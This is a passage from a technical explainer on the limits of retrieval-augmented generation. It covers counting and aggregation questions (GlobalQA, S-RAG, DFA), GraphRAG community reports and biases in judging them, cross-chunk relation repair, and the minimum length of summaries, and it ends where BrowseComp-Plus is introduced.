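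GPT-4.1 and o3 are also old models. Kim and colleagues chose them because their training data ended before any of the projects' papers appeared. Claude Fable 5.1 did better, at more than a dollar per question, but it may have seen most of those papers in training. GPT-5.6 Sol provides a cleaner test because its training data ended after one group of the papers appeared but before a second group did. On core questions, it beat embedding search by 7 points for the earlier group and 6 for the later one, so remembering the papers probably doesn't explain its lead. But each group had only 23 papers, and no agent beat embedding search on their subfield questions.

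The older agents failed mostly because they did not find the papers. Embedding search placed 70% of the marked papers in its top 100, and the agents found almost none of the rest. They had less trouble recognising why a paper mattered. When GPT-4.1 explained how marked papers in its top 20 could help, 76% of its explanations matched the author's, though GPT-4.1 also judged the matches. Rewording the questions did not consistently help, and searching with invented abstracts of possible papers cut recall on core questions from 40% to 23%.

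Follow-up searches did sometimes work. One question asked about speeding up diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. The o3 agent searched for work on how these models produce low frequencies before high ones, and found a marked paper that embedding search had ranked below 100th. The agent had supplied an intermediate idea that the question didn't mention, much like the B in Swanson's procedure.

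Kim and colleagues also found that papers the authors had rejected were at least as similar to the questions as the ones they had marked. The rejected papers were likely to be similar because they had become candidates only if the project's paper cited them or a search ranked them highly. Ranking by similarity still put 48% of the marked papers in the top 20 out of 191,000, which is thousands of times better than chance. Similarity can narrow the search to related papers, but it is much less useful for choosing the one with the needed idea.

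### Links that are visible only in hindsight

The authors marked the papers after finishing their projects, when they already knew which ideas had worked. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues gave an agent the finished paper's title and abstract along with the question. Its recall rose from 39% to 50% on core questions and from 47% to 49% on subfield questions, so it still missed about half of the marked papers.

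Some of these misses may reflect differences of opinion. For one project, Kim and colleagues compared the choices of three coauthors. The others picked only 43 to 60% of the papers the first author had marked, so 100% recall is probably not a realistic target.

The test is also unlikely to include links that nobody has noticed. The authors chose from papers that their own work cited or that BM25 or Qwen3 had found. A useful paper that was neither cited nor similar to the question would probably not have been on the list, and a system that returned it would get no credit. A similar test built from the Raynaud's literature of 1985 would have given no credit for finding a paper on fish oil. Selecting papers this way may also inflate the scores of embedding search on subfield questions, especially Qwen3's, because 44% of the marked papers for those questions were uncited and so came from one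 of those searches.

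## Questions that need every matching document: counting résumés in GlobalQA

Each record of a company in Portugal is easy to recognise, because it names the country or one of its cities. But counting all such companies is hard for a retrieval system, because missing one record makes the count wrong. Other aggregation questions, such as rankings and averages, are also hard, because their answers depend on every document that meets a condition.

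### Why a fixed k cannot count

Suppose a system answers with one embedding search that returns the top 20 chunks (k = 20), and each record is a single chunk. Suppose also that the search is perfect, so every record of a company in Portugal ranks above all the others. In one version of the corpus, 37 companies have their head office in Portugal. In a second version, the 16 lowest-ranked of those records give a head office in Spain instead, so 21 companies match, and nothing else changes. The search returns the same 20 records from both versions, so the system cannot count both correctly.

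1. An embedding search scores each record from the question and that record's text alone. The top 20 records have the same text in both versions, so they keep their scores, and the edited records rank below them because they no longer match.
2. The language model therefore receives the same question and the same 20 records both times.
3. The same prompt produces the same answer, which cannot be both 37 and 21. If the model picks its answers partly at random, its chances of being right in the two versions add up to 100% at most.

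Neither a better embedding model nor a better language model would help, since the ranking is already perfect and the prompt doesn't contain the missing information. The system can count up to 19 matches, because the 20 retrieved records then include at least one from another country, which shows that there are no more matches to find. If there are 20 or more matches, all 20 retrieved records match, and the system can't tell how many others exist. The proof does not apply if a document states the total, or if the system can search again or change k.

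Packing r records into each chunk only raises the threshold from k to k·r. With k = 20 and r = 5, the model receives 100 records, which is enough to distinguish 21 matches from 37 but not 101 from 137. Reaching that threshold also requires matching records to share chunks. If the 140 Portuguese companies from the earlier example are scattered at random, the 20 chunks with the most matches will hold only about 45 of them.

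When k is 20, recall can't exceed k/m, which is 95% for 21 matches, 54% for 37 and 14% for 140. Even 95% recall, which would be excellent for most purposes, would still give the wrong count.

A larger k removes the ceiling, but the search still has to find every matching record. The chances of finding each one multiply, as they do for the steps of a multi-hop chain. A search that finds each record 95% of the time, independently of the others, would find all 37 only 15% of the time. To find all 37 about 90% of the time, it would need to find each record about 99.7% of the time. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a test on generated company documents, includes questions for which 4 to 10 documents each hold part of the answer. These documents would fit within a k of 20, but missing one is enough to make a count or comparison wrong.

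### The GlobalQA test

GlobalQA contains more than 13,000 aggregation questions about some 2,000 real résumés. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) describe how they built the questions in *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation*. A program chose a few searches and a way to combine their results. The language model DeepSeek-V3 then went through the whole corpus to add matching résumés that the searches had missed. The system calculated the answer and only then turned these steps into a question.

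In GlobalQA, 42.6% of the questions need more than 20 résumés, and none needs more than 50 because Luo and colleagues removed those that did. Some questions ask how many résumés match, and the rest ask for the matching résumés' ID numbers: the smallest or largest, a sorted list, or the first few in order. One question asks for the smallest ID among résumés related to an aviation quality inspector, a construction manager with experience of oil and gas tanks, or collaboration.

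With Qwen2.5-14B as the language model and k set to 20, ordinary RAG did best among the existing methods, with an F1 score of 1.51 out of 100. IRCoT, which alternates reasoning with search, scored 0.09. GlobalRAG, which Luo and colleagues designed for these questions, scored 6.63. It retrieves whole résumés, uses a small language model to discard irrelevant ones, and passes the rest to programs that count, sort or find the highest or lowest values.

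Most of the improvement came from the programs. In a separate set of runs, the full system scored 7.27. Without the filter it scored 6.74, and without the filter or the programs it scored 1.51.

### What the low scores measure

When Luo and colleagues replaced whole résumés with 512-token chunks, the score fell from 7.27 to 0.40. They argue that chunking separates facts that belong together. But the chunks apparently carried no document IDs, since they could not work out which résumés the system had retrieved. More than four fifths of the questions require IDs in the answer, so a system without them would fail those questions even if each chunk kept its facts together. Attaching the ID to every chunk, as other systems attach a title, might have recovered much of the loss. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about chunking itself.

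The scoring also affects the results. F1 here measures word overlap between the answer and the reference, so a list with half the right IDs earns partial credit, but a count of 36 earns nothing if the right answer is 37. GlobalRAG scored 14.65 on sorted lists and 0.01 on counts. It therefore almost never gave the exact count, though its counts may have been close.

The limit of 20 documents explains surprisingly little. Luo and colleagues also report a document F1, which combines recall with the share of returned documents that belong to the evidence set. The best possible value for a question is

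2 · min(k, m) / (k + m)

With k at 20, a perfect search would score 57% on a question that needs 50 documents and 18% on one that needs two, because most of the 20 are then unnecessary. Given how many documents GlobalQA's questions need, it would average at least 50%. Ordinary RAG averaged 8.09%, so it failed mostly because it ranked the wrong résumés first. One likely reason is that a single query vector had to match several unrelated descriptions, such as the inspector, the construction manager and collaboration.

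### Training models to use search tools

The models in these tests were small and had not been trained for the task. In *MARAG-R1*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen2.5 models to use meaning-based search, keyword search, a document filter and programs for counting and sorting. The models first learned to imitate demonstrations by GPT-4, then practised with reinforcement learning that rewarded them for answering correctly, finding the right documents and avoiding unnecessary tool use.

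For the question about the smallest ID, the trained model searched for each description separately, so no single search had to find every résumé it needed. It found 4 résumés for the inspector, 6 for the construction manager and 34 for collaboration. It combined them into a set of 44 and used a program to pick the smallest ID, 21, which was correct.

The table shows F1 scores with Qwen2.5-14B.

| System | Count | Smallest or largest | Sorted list | First few | Average |
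|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.78 | 1.51 |
| GlobalRAG | 0.01 | 4.80 | 14.65 | 7.92 | 6.63 |
| MARAG-R1 | 6.05 | 39.20 | 40.50 | 32.65 | 31.22 |

Without training, the same model averaged only 8.63 with the same tools. Training raised its score about 3.6 times, which means much of the original failure was not inherent in retrieval. But scores on counting questions improved far less than the rest. A system can miss most of the evidence and still name the smallest ID correctly, as long as it finds that one résumé and doesn't include a wrong one with a smaller ID. A count is right only if the system finds every match and nothing else, or if its errors cancel out.

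*Learning to Program Retrievals* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short programs that run several searches, merge the results and calculate the answer. These programs can process many documents without putting them in the prompt. The model scored 19.11 on average and 6.05 on counts. The average is not comparable with the 31.22 above, because the two studies scored answers differently and only the earlier one used demonstrations. MARAG-R1 scored 12.08 when Kim, Xiao and colleagues trained it under their own conditions.

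Counting remained difficult partly because the model had to guess how many résumés to keep. Its instructions include the warning that "the top_k you choose IS the answer set". The example counting program in those instructions merges two searches, keeps the best 20 résumés and counts them. It would print 20 whether 21 or 37 résumés matched.

### Stronger models on larger corpora

Larger models have the same problem when the search returns too little. In *CorpusQA*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions about financial reports, universities and property, such as which universities graduate over 90% of their students and have fewer than 5,000 undergraduates. With RAG, the model answered 55.9% of questions correctly when the corpora averaged 92,500 tokens. Every document had at least 10,240 tokens, so a corpus of that size held at most about nine documents. Accuracy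 fell to 17.4% at 905,000 tokens, 2.4% at 3.7 million and 1.2% at 7.8 million. Lu and colleagues point out that accurate answers were impossible in the largest corpora because the search returned fewer chunks than there were documents.

Retrieval caused only part of the difficulty. When Lu and colleagues had Gemini read each corpus from beginning to end while updating fixed-length notes, its accuracy was higher at every corpus size but still fell from 67.6% to 11.1% as the corpus grew. Models can make mistakes in combining text even when all of it fits in the context window, as a later section on OOLONG explains. Newer models of late 2026 may well make fewer such mistakes, but they cannot count documents that the search leaves out.

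### Turning documents into a table

Counting companies by country requires only one fact from each 600-token record. If a system copies that fact from every record into a table in advance, a database can count the rows and k no longer matters. *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (Koshorek, Granot and colleagues, 2025) describes S-RAG, a system that builds and uses such a table in three steps.

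1. GPT-4o proposes a schema, the list of columns the table will have. It drafts one from sample documents and then revises it with sample questions, using 12 documents and 10 questions in all. Each column gets a name, a data type, a description and a few example values.
2. A language model reads every document and fills in one row, leaving a cell empty if the document doesn't give the value. A program checks that each value has the right type.
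3. When a question arrives, a language model translates it into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. It also receives a summary of each column, such as the range of its numbers or the distinct words in it, so that it can tell whether the table uses "Portugal" or "PT".

For the company corpus, the query might be `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM companies WHERE country = 'Portugal'`. The database checks all 1,000 rows and returns 140. The system has to read the whole corpus once to fill the table, but it can then answer other questions about the same columns without rereading the corpus.

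Koshorek and colleagues tested S-RAG on 350 generated hotel pages, 22 Wikipedia articles on football World Cups, and 50 aggregation questions from FinanceBench, which covers company filings. They compared it with ordinary retrieval of 40 chunks, with a prompt containing as much of the corpus as would fit, and with an OpenAI agent that could search the files repeatedly. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4o judged correct.

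| Method | Hotels | World Cup | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk retrieval | 33.1 | 67.6 | 59.8 |
| As much text as fits | 47.3 | 44.1 | 4.0 |
| OpenAI search agent | 18.4 | 56.6 | 59.3 |
| S-RAG, inferred schema | 51.8 | 76.9 | 23.4 |
| S-RAG, schema written with human help | 89.9 | 85.6 | 72.5 |

S-RAG used GPT-4o to write its answers, while chunk retrieval and the long prompts used o3, a stronger reasoning model, so the answering model is unlikely to explain the difference. One World Cup question asked for the average number of goals per tournament. Chunk retrieval supplied totals for only 13 of the 22 tournaments, and o3 correctly averaged those to get 133.8. S-RAG gave the right answer, 123.64.

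The hotel results are the clearest evidence against ordinary retrieval, because o3 could answer only 4.9% of the hotel questions without documents, compared with 71.2% of the World Cup questions. But the hotel pages also suit S-RAG unusually well. Koshorek and colleagues generated a table of hotels and then had a language model write a page from each row, so the facts that the questions needed were certain to fit in a table. Ordinary documents may not fit one set of columns as well.

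The choice of columns made a large difference. On FinanceBench, the inferred schema described one column as "The capital expenditure of the company" without specifying a unit, so the table recorded both one million and one billion as 1. Writing a better schema took a few hours, which is reasonable for a collection that people will query often. But that schema included every attribute the test questions needed, and people preparing a real system won't know all the questions in advance.

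### When the table lacks a column

Suppose a user asks how many companies in Portugal sponsor a rowing club, and the table has a column for country but none for sponsorship. In such cases, S-RAG's hybrid mode uses SQL to select the 140 Portuguese records, then runs ordinary chunk retrieval on those records alone.

This makes the search easier but brings back the fixed k. If 30 of the 140 companies sponsor a club and k is 20, the count is wrong again. If the user asks about companies in any country, no column narrows the search.

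Koshorek and colleagues tested the hybrid mode on all 150 FinanceBench questions, using the schema written with human help. It answered 70.2% correctly, compared with 67.7% for chunk retrieval. Most of those questions need only one document, so the result is weak evidence of how well the hybrid mode would count when a column is missing.

The more reliable fix is to add a sponsorship column, which requires reading all 1,000 records again. *ScheMatiQ* (2026) describes a system that uses the research question and the documents to choose the columns. Experts can then correct the columns, the values and the choice of what each row represents. Choosing the columns after the question is known avoids having to predict it, which is a problem for any summary made in advance, but a question about a new attribute requires another pass through the documents.

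### Filtering instead of ranking

Another approach works on the text itself, without a table or a fixed k. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text*, define the complete answer to a question q about a corpus C as

Ans(q, C) = ⋃ Ans(q, c), combined over all chunks c in C

Ans(q, c) is the set of things, such as companies or papers, that chunk c shows to meet the question's conditions. The union merges duplicates. This definition includes every chunk, but it assumes that a single chunk can show that something meets all the conditions. That assumption fails when a chunk boundary separates a company's country from its sponsorships.

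Having a language model judge every chunk for every question would be slow, so their method, DFA, approximates the definition in three stages.

First, the system looks for ambiguity in the question. "How many experiments mention dataset X?" could be asking for a count of papers or of sections of papers, and in an example from Zhu and colleagues, the answers are 52 and 136. The system asks the user which meaning is right before searching.

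Next, a language model filters the whole corpus by exact or approximate word matches. For a question about papers on law, it might keep chunks that contain "legal" or "law". It saves the chunks it discards so it can loosen the filter if it proves too strict. Finally, the language model reads the remaining chunks in batches, however many there are, and merges duplicate findings. A relevant chunk can still be lost if it contains none of the words in the filter.

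Zhu and colleagues tested DFA on AGGBench, a set of questions such as how many datasets researchers use for multi-hop questions. Only 178 of the 16,294 chunks in its corpus of research papers hold evidence for any of the questions. With GPT-4o-mini, DFA kept 21.1% of those 178 chunks, while the next best method, HippoRAG, kept 9.2%. On a smaller corpus without the unrelated papers, DFA kept 62.3%, and no other method kept more than 9.6%.

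Finding more evidence did not always produce better counts. On the full corpus, DFA's counts were off by 3.17 on average, while ordinary RAG's were off by 2.33 even though it found less than 1% of the evidence. More than half of the questions in the complete set have an answer of five or less, so a small guess is rarely far off. Average count error is therefore a poor measure of whether a system found everything.

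Returning more chunks did not help either. Zhu and colleagues raised k from 5 to 50 for ordinary RAG on the smaller corpus. Recall stayed below 10%, and the average error rose from 46% to 186% of the correct count, presumably because the model counted irrelevant material.

With Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model, DFA's recall on the full corpus rose to 49.0% and its average count error fell to 2.87. It still missed about half of the evidence. Some of its failures came from poorly chosen filter settings, which a better model might avoid.

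Zhu and colleagues produced AGGBench's reference answers with a more exhaustive method than DFA. A language model judged each question against all 4,755 chunks in the smaller corpus. People then checked the likely matches and changed about 10% of the model's labels, but the reference answers could still be missing matches that the model had wrongly rejected. Reading every record in the company corpus to count the rowing-club sponsors would take about 600,000 tokens, 100 times as many as reading the ten whole records that a search might return.

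## Questions about a whole collection: GraphRAG and summaries made in advance

Some questions can't be answered from any single chunk and have no definite set of matching documents. A user of the company corpus might ask, "What were the main problems these companies had last year?" Each of the 1,000 records describes only one company's year. A search would return the ten chunks closest in wording to the question, and the language model might present those few companies' problems as typical. A table like those built for counting would not help much, because someone would first have to decide what kinds of problem to record.

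To answer questions about a whole collection, Microsoft's GraphRAG has a language model summarise the corpus in advance. Like HippoRAG, it links entities in a graph, but it uses the links mainly to decide which facts to summarise together.

### From chunks to community reports

*From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that amounts to five steps, the first four of which take place before anyone asks a question.

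1. The system splits the documents into chunks, 600 tokens long in their tests. A language model lists the entities in each chunk, such as people and companies, and the relations between them, with a short description of each.
2. The system merges entities that have exactly the same name into one point of a graph and links the related ones. A relation that turns up repeatedly gets a heavier link.
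3. A clustering algorithm called Leiden divides the graph into communities, which are groups of closely linked entities. It then divides each community into smaller ones until it can split them no further.
4. A language model writes a report on each community. For the smallest communities it works from the descriptions of entities and relations, best-connected first, until the prompt is full. For larger ones, reports on the communities inside them replace the details that do not fit.
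5. When a question arrives, the system shuffles all the reports from one level and divides them into batches. The model writes a partial answer from each batch and rates its helpfulness from 0 to 100. The system drops answers rated 0, puts the others into one prompt in order of rating until it is full, and asks for a final answer.

In the company corpus, one community might consist of brewers and the maltsters and bottle makers that supply them, and its report might mention that several of these companies had sold plants. The fifth step uses every report at the chosen level, so no top-k cutoff excludes part of the corpus. Details can still be lost during extraction, in the reports, or when the final prompt fills up.

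Extraction can also add claims that are not in the source text. In an example from Edge and colleagues, a passage states that Quantum Systems acquired the chipmaker NeoChip in 2016 and that NeoChip's shares have just started trading. The extracted relation is that Quantum Systems owned NeoChip until the shares were listed, which is a reasonable guess but is not stated in the passage.

### The first experiment

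Edge and colleagues tested GraphRAG on roughly 1 million tokens of podcast interviews about technology and 1.7 million tokens of news articles. They had a language model generate the test questions from a short description of each corpus. It listed five kinds of user, five tasks for each user and five questions for each task, for a total of 125 questions per corpus. One question was how the podcast guests see the effect of privacy laws on technology.

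Such questions have no reference answers, so Edge and colleagues had a language model compare the systems' answers in pairs. It judged them on comprehensiveness, diversity (the range of perspectives), and empowerment (how well an answer helps readers reach their own judgement). A fourth criterion, directness, served as a check, because a fuller answer should usually be less direct. They allowed ties and ran every comparison five times.

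The methods that covered the whole corpus beat ordinary chunk retrieval on comprehensiveness in 72 to 83% of comparisons for the podcasts and 72 to 80% for the news. They won on diversity in 75 to 82% of comparisons for the podcasts and 62 to 71% for the news. Chunk retrieval gave more direct answers, and the results for empowerment were mixed.

One of the methods that beat chunk retrieval used no graph and applied the fifth step directly to the source text, batch by batch. GraphRAG was only narrowly more comprehensive than this method, winning 57% of comparisons with its mid-level podcast reports and 64% with its lowest-level news reports. Most of the advantage over chunk retrieval therefore seems to have come from covering the whole corpus. The graph mainly helped by reducing the amount of text to read for each question. The top-level podcast reports contained about 27,000 tokens, while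 the transcripts contained just over a million, and top-level reports still won at least 72% of comprehensiveness comparisons against chunk retrieval. Building the podcast graph took 281 minutes.

Edge and colleagues also counted the separate factual claims in each answer. Answers about the news collection averaged 25 claims with chunk retrieval and 32 to 34 with GraphRAG. These counts are consistent with the judge's ratings, but longer answers tend to contain more claims, and nobody checked whether the claims were true.

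### Bias in the judging

This way of judging became standard for graph systems, including a lighter one called LightRAG. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, tested it by having LightRAG answer the same questions twice and comparing the two sets of answers. The sets should have come out about equal, but 90% of the time GPT-4o-mini preferred the one whose answers were longer and came first in the prompt.

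The order or length of the answers alone was enough to affect the result. In separate comparisons of LightRAG with itself, the answers shown first could lead by more than 30 percentage points. With the order balanced, an extra 25 tokens in answers of about 200 tokens could produce a lead of more than 50 points.

Zeng and colleagues then compared several systems using answers of similar length, shown in both orders, and 25 rounds of judging with ties allowed. LightRAG's win rate against chunk retrieval on agriculture textbooks fell from the published 66.7% to 39.1%. Part of the drop comes from allowing ties, but chunk retrieval came out ahead of LightRAG across the three corpora. Microsoft's GraphRAG still beat chunk retrieval, by less than 8 points on average.

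That figure is not a direct correction of the original 72 to 83%, because the questions were different. Zeng and colleagues based theirs on specific parts of the text because they had found that questions written from rough summaries were often unanswerable. One such question, about a Harry Potter novel, was which quantitative methods could predict box office success. GraphRAG was designed for broad questions, and chunk retrieval did much worse on the broadest of the new questions than on the narrower ones. The graph systems' advantage also tended to grow with the size of the corpus.

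Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025), in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, also found that a model's judgments of meeting summaries depended on the order in which it saw them. They tested two forms of GraphRAG. Local search retrieves the descriptions, relations and low-level reports of entities that match the question, while global search uses high-level reports. GPT-4o judged local search more comprehensive than chunk retrieval 97% of the time in one order and 12% in the other. With the newer GPT-5.4, the figures were 44% and 12%.

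Global search won on comprehensiveness only 29% of the time with GPT-4o as judge and 3% with GPT-5.4, averaged over both orders. It did better on diversity, winning 91% and 57% of the time. Most queries in these tests were about particular people or events, so the details that high-level reports leave out mattered more than they would for a question about themes. The results are good evidence against using such reports for every question, but weaker evidence against using them for the questions GraphRAG was built for.

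It is therefore unclear how much of the original lead would remain in a fairer comparison. Running each comparison five times averages out random variation, but it doesn't correct for a preference for longer answers. Counting claims has a similar weakness. *TRIAGE* (2026) also warns that when a model can answer from memory, a correct answer can hide a failed search, as in the multi-hop tests.

### When a graph is worth building

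Tests whose questions have known answers avoid most of these problems. Han and colleagues used several, including MultiHop-RAG, which is built on the same news collection that Edge and colleagues used. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with Llama 3.1 8B. For unanswerable questions, the correct response is to say that the corpus has too little information.

| Method | Inference | Comparison | Temporal | Unanswerable | Overall |
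|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk retrieval | 92.2 | 57.6 | 30.7 | 96.0 | 67.0 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 86.9 | 60.6 | 50.6 | 80.1 | 69.0 |
| GraphRAG, global search | 89.3 | 64.0 | 53.3 | 19.3 | 64.4 |
| RAPTOR | 91.9 | 55.3 | 45.3 | 90.0 | 68.8 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 91.5 | 58.4 | 49.9 | 85.7 | 70.3 |

Global search did best on questions that compare reports or concern the timing of events. But it recognised fewer than a fifth of the unanswerable questions, perhaps because a broad report nearly always contains something that sounds relevant. Han and colleagues describe a global search that used only the reports most similar to the question, whereas the original procedure uses all of them.

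Part of local search's advantage came from longer prompts. Local search supplied about 9,800 tokens per question, while chunk retrieval supplied about 3,600. With the larger Llama 3.1 70B, chunk retrieval's score rose from 65.8% to 71.0% when it could return about as much text as local search, which scored 71.2%. Local search still scored higher on temporal questions, 49.1% to 43.7%.

For questions about single facts, a graph is usually unnecessary. On Natural Questions, chunk retrieval had an F1 score of 64.8, local search 63.0 and global search 54.5. Graphs can also bring in loosely related material. *LinearRAG* (2025) reports that graph systems found somewhat more of the evidence than chunk retrieval, but that the relevance of what they returned was 37 to 55%, compared with 63% for chunk retrieval. These figures come from GraphRAG-Bench, a set of tasks that ranges from finding a fact to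 creative writing. Xiang, Wu and colleagues introduced it in *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) because they thought existing tests rarely required a system to combine many facts, for example to explain why a company failed in one market.

RAPTOR, a system from 2024, makes summaries in advance without extracting entities. It groups similar chunks, has a language model summarise each group, and repeats the process on the summaries to build a tree. A search can return original chunks or summaries from any level. In the table, RAPTOR scored higher than chunk retrieval on temporal questions, and its score on unanswerable ones dropped far less from the chunk retrieval score than global search's did. On LongBench-v2, a test with long documents, Han and colleagues found that RAPTOR beat chunk retrieval on questions about one document (41.2 to 37.5) but only matched it on questions about several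 (both 35.1). It used 86 million tokens on that test, compared with 33 million for chunk retrieval and 221 million for HippoRAG 2. A search of the tree still returns a limited number of items, so it may miss themes that the original GraphRAG procedure would reach by using every report.

Graphs take more computation to build than ordinary indexes, and often more to use. For MultiHop-RAG, Han and colleagues needed 135 seconds to build an ordinary index and 5,560 seconds to build GraphRAG's. Zeng and colleagues found that GraphRAG used an average of 326,200 tokens per question, compared with 4,213 for chunk retrieval.

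Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Graph Structure Worth Its Cost?*, reduced the cost with EffiRAG, which writes no community reports. The graph helps find relevant passages, and the language model answers from both the original text and the extracted relations. For 20 documents and 120 questions, indexing and answering cost $0.14 with chunk retrieval, $0.41 (about three times as much) with EffiRAG and $0.95 with LightRAG. A model that compared each pair of answers in both orders consistently preferred EffiRAG's on 58 questions, about half, and chunk retrieval's on 15. It had no consistent preference on the other 47.

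Much of the benefit may not require a language model to extract relations. A version of EffiRAG that picked out noun phrases with a simpler program cost $0.23, and the full version beat it by only 44 questions to 26. *Corpus-Guided Dual-Path Propagation for Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) likewise finds that a graph without explicit relations can outperform conventional RAG.

### Relations that no single chunk contains

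GraphRAG extracts relations one chunk at a time, so its graph can miss facts split across a chunk boundary. Relations from different chunks can still connect through a shared name, as in HippoRAG's graph. But GraphRAG never records a relation that is clear only from reading two chunks together.

*Beyond Chunk-Local Extraction* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the novel *Voodoo Planet*. The question is where the ship's medic, Tau, confronts a man called Lumbrilo. Some chunks describe the fight, and another describes the swamp where it takes place. HippoRAG 2's graph contained the facts that Tau approached and defeated Lumbrilo, but not the location. The system answered that they met on a camping ground, but the expected answer was a swamp.

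CROSSAUG, the repair method that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues published in May 2026, avoids having a language model read every combination of chunks, which would be too expensive. The 50 books in one of their tests averaged 191 chunks, or about 18,000 pairs per book, and some relations span three or more chunks. To estimate where the graph has gaps, CROSSAUG deletes entities and relations from small parts of it and trains a neural network to tell the damaged parts from intact ones. The network then scores parts of the real graph. For those that look most incomplete, a language model reads the underlying passages together and proposes new relations, citing the chunks that support each one. The system discards any relation without a valid citation.

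The gains were small but fairly consistent. CROSSAUG raised HippoRAG 2's F1 score from 40.0 to 41.3 on MuSiQue and from 32.7 to 33.8 on LiteraryQA, the test with 50 books. The gains were 0.4 points on HotpotQA and 0.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The gain on MuSiQue disappeared when the language model worked on randomly chosen parts of the graph instead, so the network's choices evidently mattered.

On LiteraryQA, CROSSAUG took 5.7 hours and used almost as many input tokens as building the original graph. In a sample from all four tests, another model judged 84% of the added relations correct. The three systems that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues extended do not use community reports, and the test questions were about specific facts, so it is still unknown whether the added relations would improve answers about themes.

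### How much a summary must keep

Even if extraction were perfect, a summary would still have to contain whatever the answer requires, and it is written before anyone knows the question. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, August 2026) states this more general limit in exact terms. The paper is about AI agents that shorten their own history when it outgrows the context window, but its argument applies to any summary that replaces its source.

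The theory comes from an imagined game in which Alice has some data and Bob has a question about it that Alice doesn't know. Alice may send Bob one message, and Bob must answer using only that message and the question. They can agree on a code in advance. The one-way communication complexity of the task is the smallest message length, in bits, that keeps Bob's error rate within a chosen limit for any data and question.

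Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the minimum length of a summary equals this number. The proof is short because the two tasks are the same. The program that writes the summary corresponds to Alice, the summary to her message, and the model that answers from it to Bob. Any way of summarising is therefore a code with the same length and errors, and vice versa, so known results about communication apply directly to summaries.

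Suppose a corpus may mention any combination of N possible items, such as the suppliers in a trade directory. A user can then ask whether the corpus mentions a particular supplier, and the answer must always be right.

1. Each item is either present or absent, so there are 2^N possible sets. With three suppliers there are eight.
2. Suppose two different sets produced the same summary. At least one supplier would be in one set but not in the other. If a user asked about that supplier, the model would see the same summary and the same question in both cases, so it could not be right in both.
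3. Every set therefore needs its own summary. There are only 2^N − 1 strings shorter than N bits, which is one too few, so some summary must have at least N bits.
4. N bits are also enough, because the system can write 1 for each supplier that is present and 0 for each one that is absent.

Copying out selected items can take more space than this code. If there are 1,024 suppliers and each name takes 10 bits, copying the names could take 10,240 bits, while the code takes 1,024.

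For a short list of items, N bits is very little. A list of 1,000 suppliers needs only 125 bytes. But the requirement grows quickly when users can ask about combinations. If they can ask whether any two of the 1,000 companies trade with each other, and any pattern of trade is possible, the summary needs one bit for each of the 499,500 pairs, or about 62 kilobytes. A second, unrelated kind of link would need another 62 kilobytes.

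Usually the corpus contains only a few of the items a user could name. If it mentions s of the N possible items, an exact record needs at least

s · log₂(N/s)

bits. For 10,000 names out of a trillion possible ones, that is about 266,000 bits. A plain list of the names would take about 399,000, so even an ideal summary would be at least two thirds as long as the list. If users could ask about anything at all, including the 500th word of a record, the summary would have to determine the entire text and would amount to a compressed copy of it.

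Accepting some errors shortens the summary, but its length still grows with the number of items. If the summary never misses an item that is present but may report an absent one as present with probability ε, it needs at least s · log₂(1/ε) bits for s items in the worst case. With an error rate of 1%, that is 6.6 bits per item, or about 66,000 bits for the 10,000 names. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such summaries, needs about 44% more than this minimum.

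Tirmazi and colleagues used these figures to test Anthropic's service for shortening conversations, running on Claude Opus 4.8. They gave it 15,000 web addresses and told it that users would ask only whether a given address was on the list. The summaries were about 14,000 bits long, less than one bit per address, and mostly described the kinds of addresses on the list. When the model answered from them, it was wrong 51 to 56% of the time, no better than guessing. A Bloom filter of the same size would be wrong about a third of the time, and the theoretical minimum error rate at that size is about 26%. With the full list in its context window, the model was wrong 2% of the time.

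The summaries were therefore too short for accurate answers and also used the available bits poorly. A newer model might use those bits better, but no model could do better than the minimum at that length.

### Assumptions behind the limit

The proof concerns only how much information a summary must contain. This minimum applies no matter how capable the answering model is, but a real system may need a larger summary. For example, a string of 1,024 ones and zeros would record the suppliers perfectly, but a language model might misread it.

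The limit also depends on which questions users may ask. If they will only ever ask how many of the 1,000 companies have their head office in Portugal, the answer is a number from 0 to 1,000, and 10 bits are enough. The theorem also covers questions that follow a known pattern, with errors averaged over the questions people are likely to ask. A fairly short report could serve users who nearly always ask about themes, even if it failed on an occasional request for a detail. The limit also depends on the items, since one bit can record a few suppliers that always appear together.

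The most important assumption is that the system no longer consults the original text. This is true of GraphRAG's original procedure, which draws its final answers only from the reports. If no report mentions rowing clubs, the model can't tell whether any company sponsors one. The assumption doesn't hold for EffiRAG, because the model also reads original passages, so the graph can leave out a date or a condition as long as it leads to the right passage.

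If the original text is still available, the system isn't limited to what the summary includes, but it still has to find the right part of the text. If the reports don't mention rowing clubs, the system can't use them to choose which of the 1,000 records to open, so it must search the text again or read all of it.

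## Agents that search repeatedly: BrowseComp-Plus

A search agent can search the original text as many times as it needs. If no report mentions rowing clubs, the agent can search the company records for "rowing", read the results, and then try "regatta" or "boathouse". IRCoT, the early method that alternated reasoning with search, stopped after at most eight steps. Agents in 2026 may take more than a hundred. BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard questions about a fixed collection of web pages, tests what the extra steps achieve.

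### A fixed corpus for hard questions

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) takes its questions from BrowseComp, a 2025 test of 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find on the web. Agents normally answer these questions with a live search engine, so a higher score may reflect a better model or just a better search engine. *BrowseComp-Plus* instead gives every agent the same 100,195 documents to search, so researchers can change the search tool while keeping the model the same.

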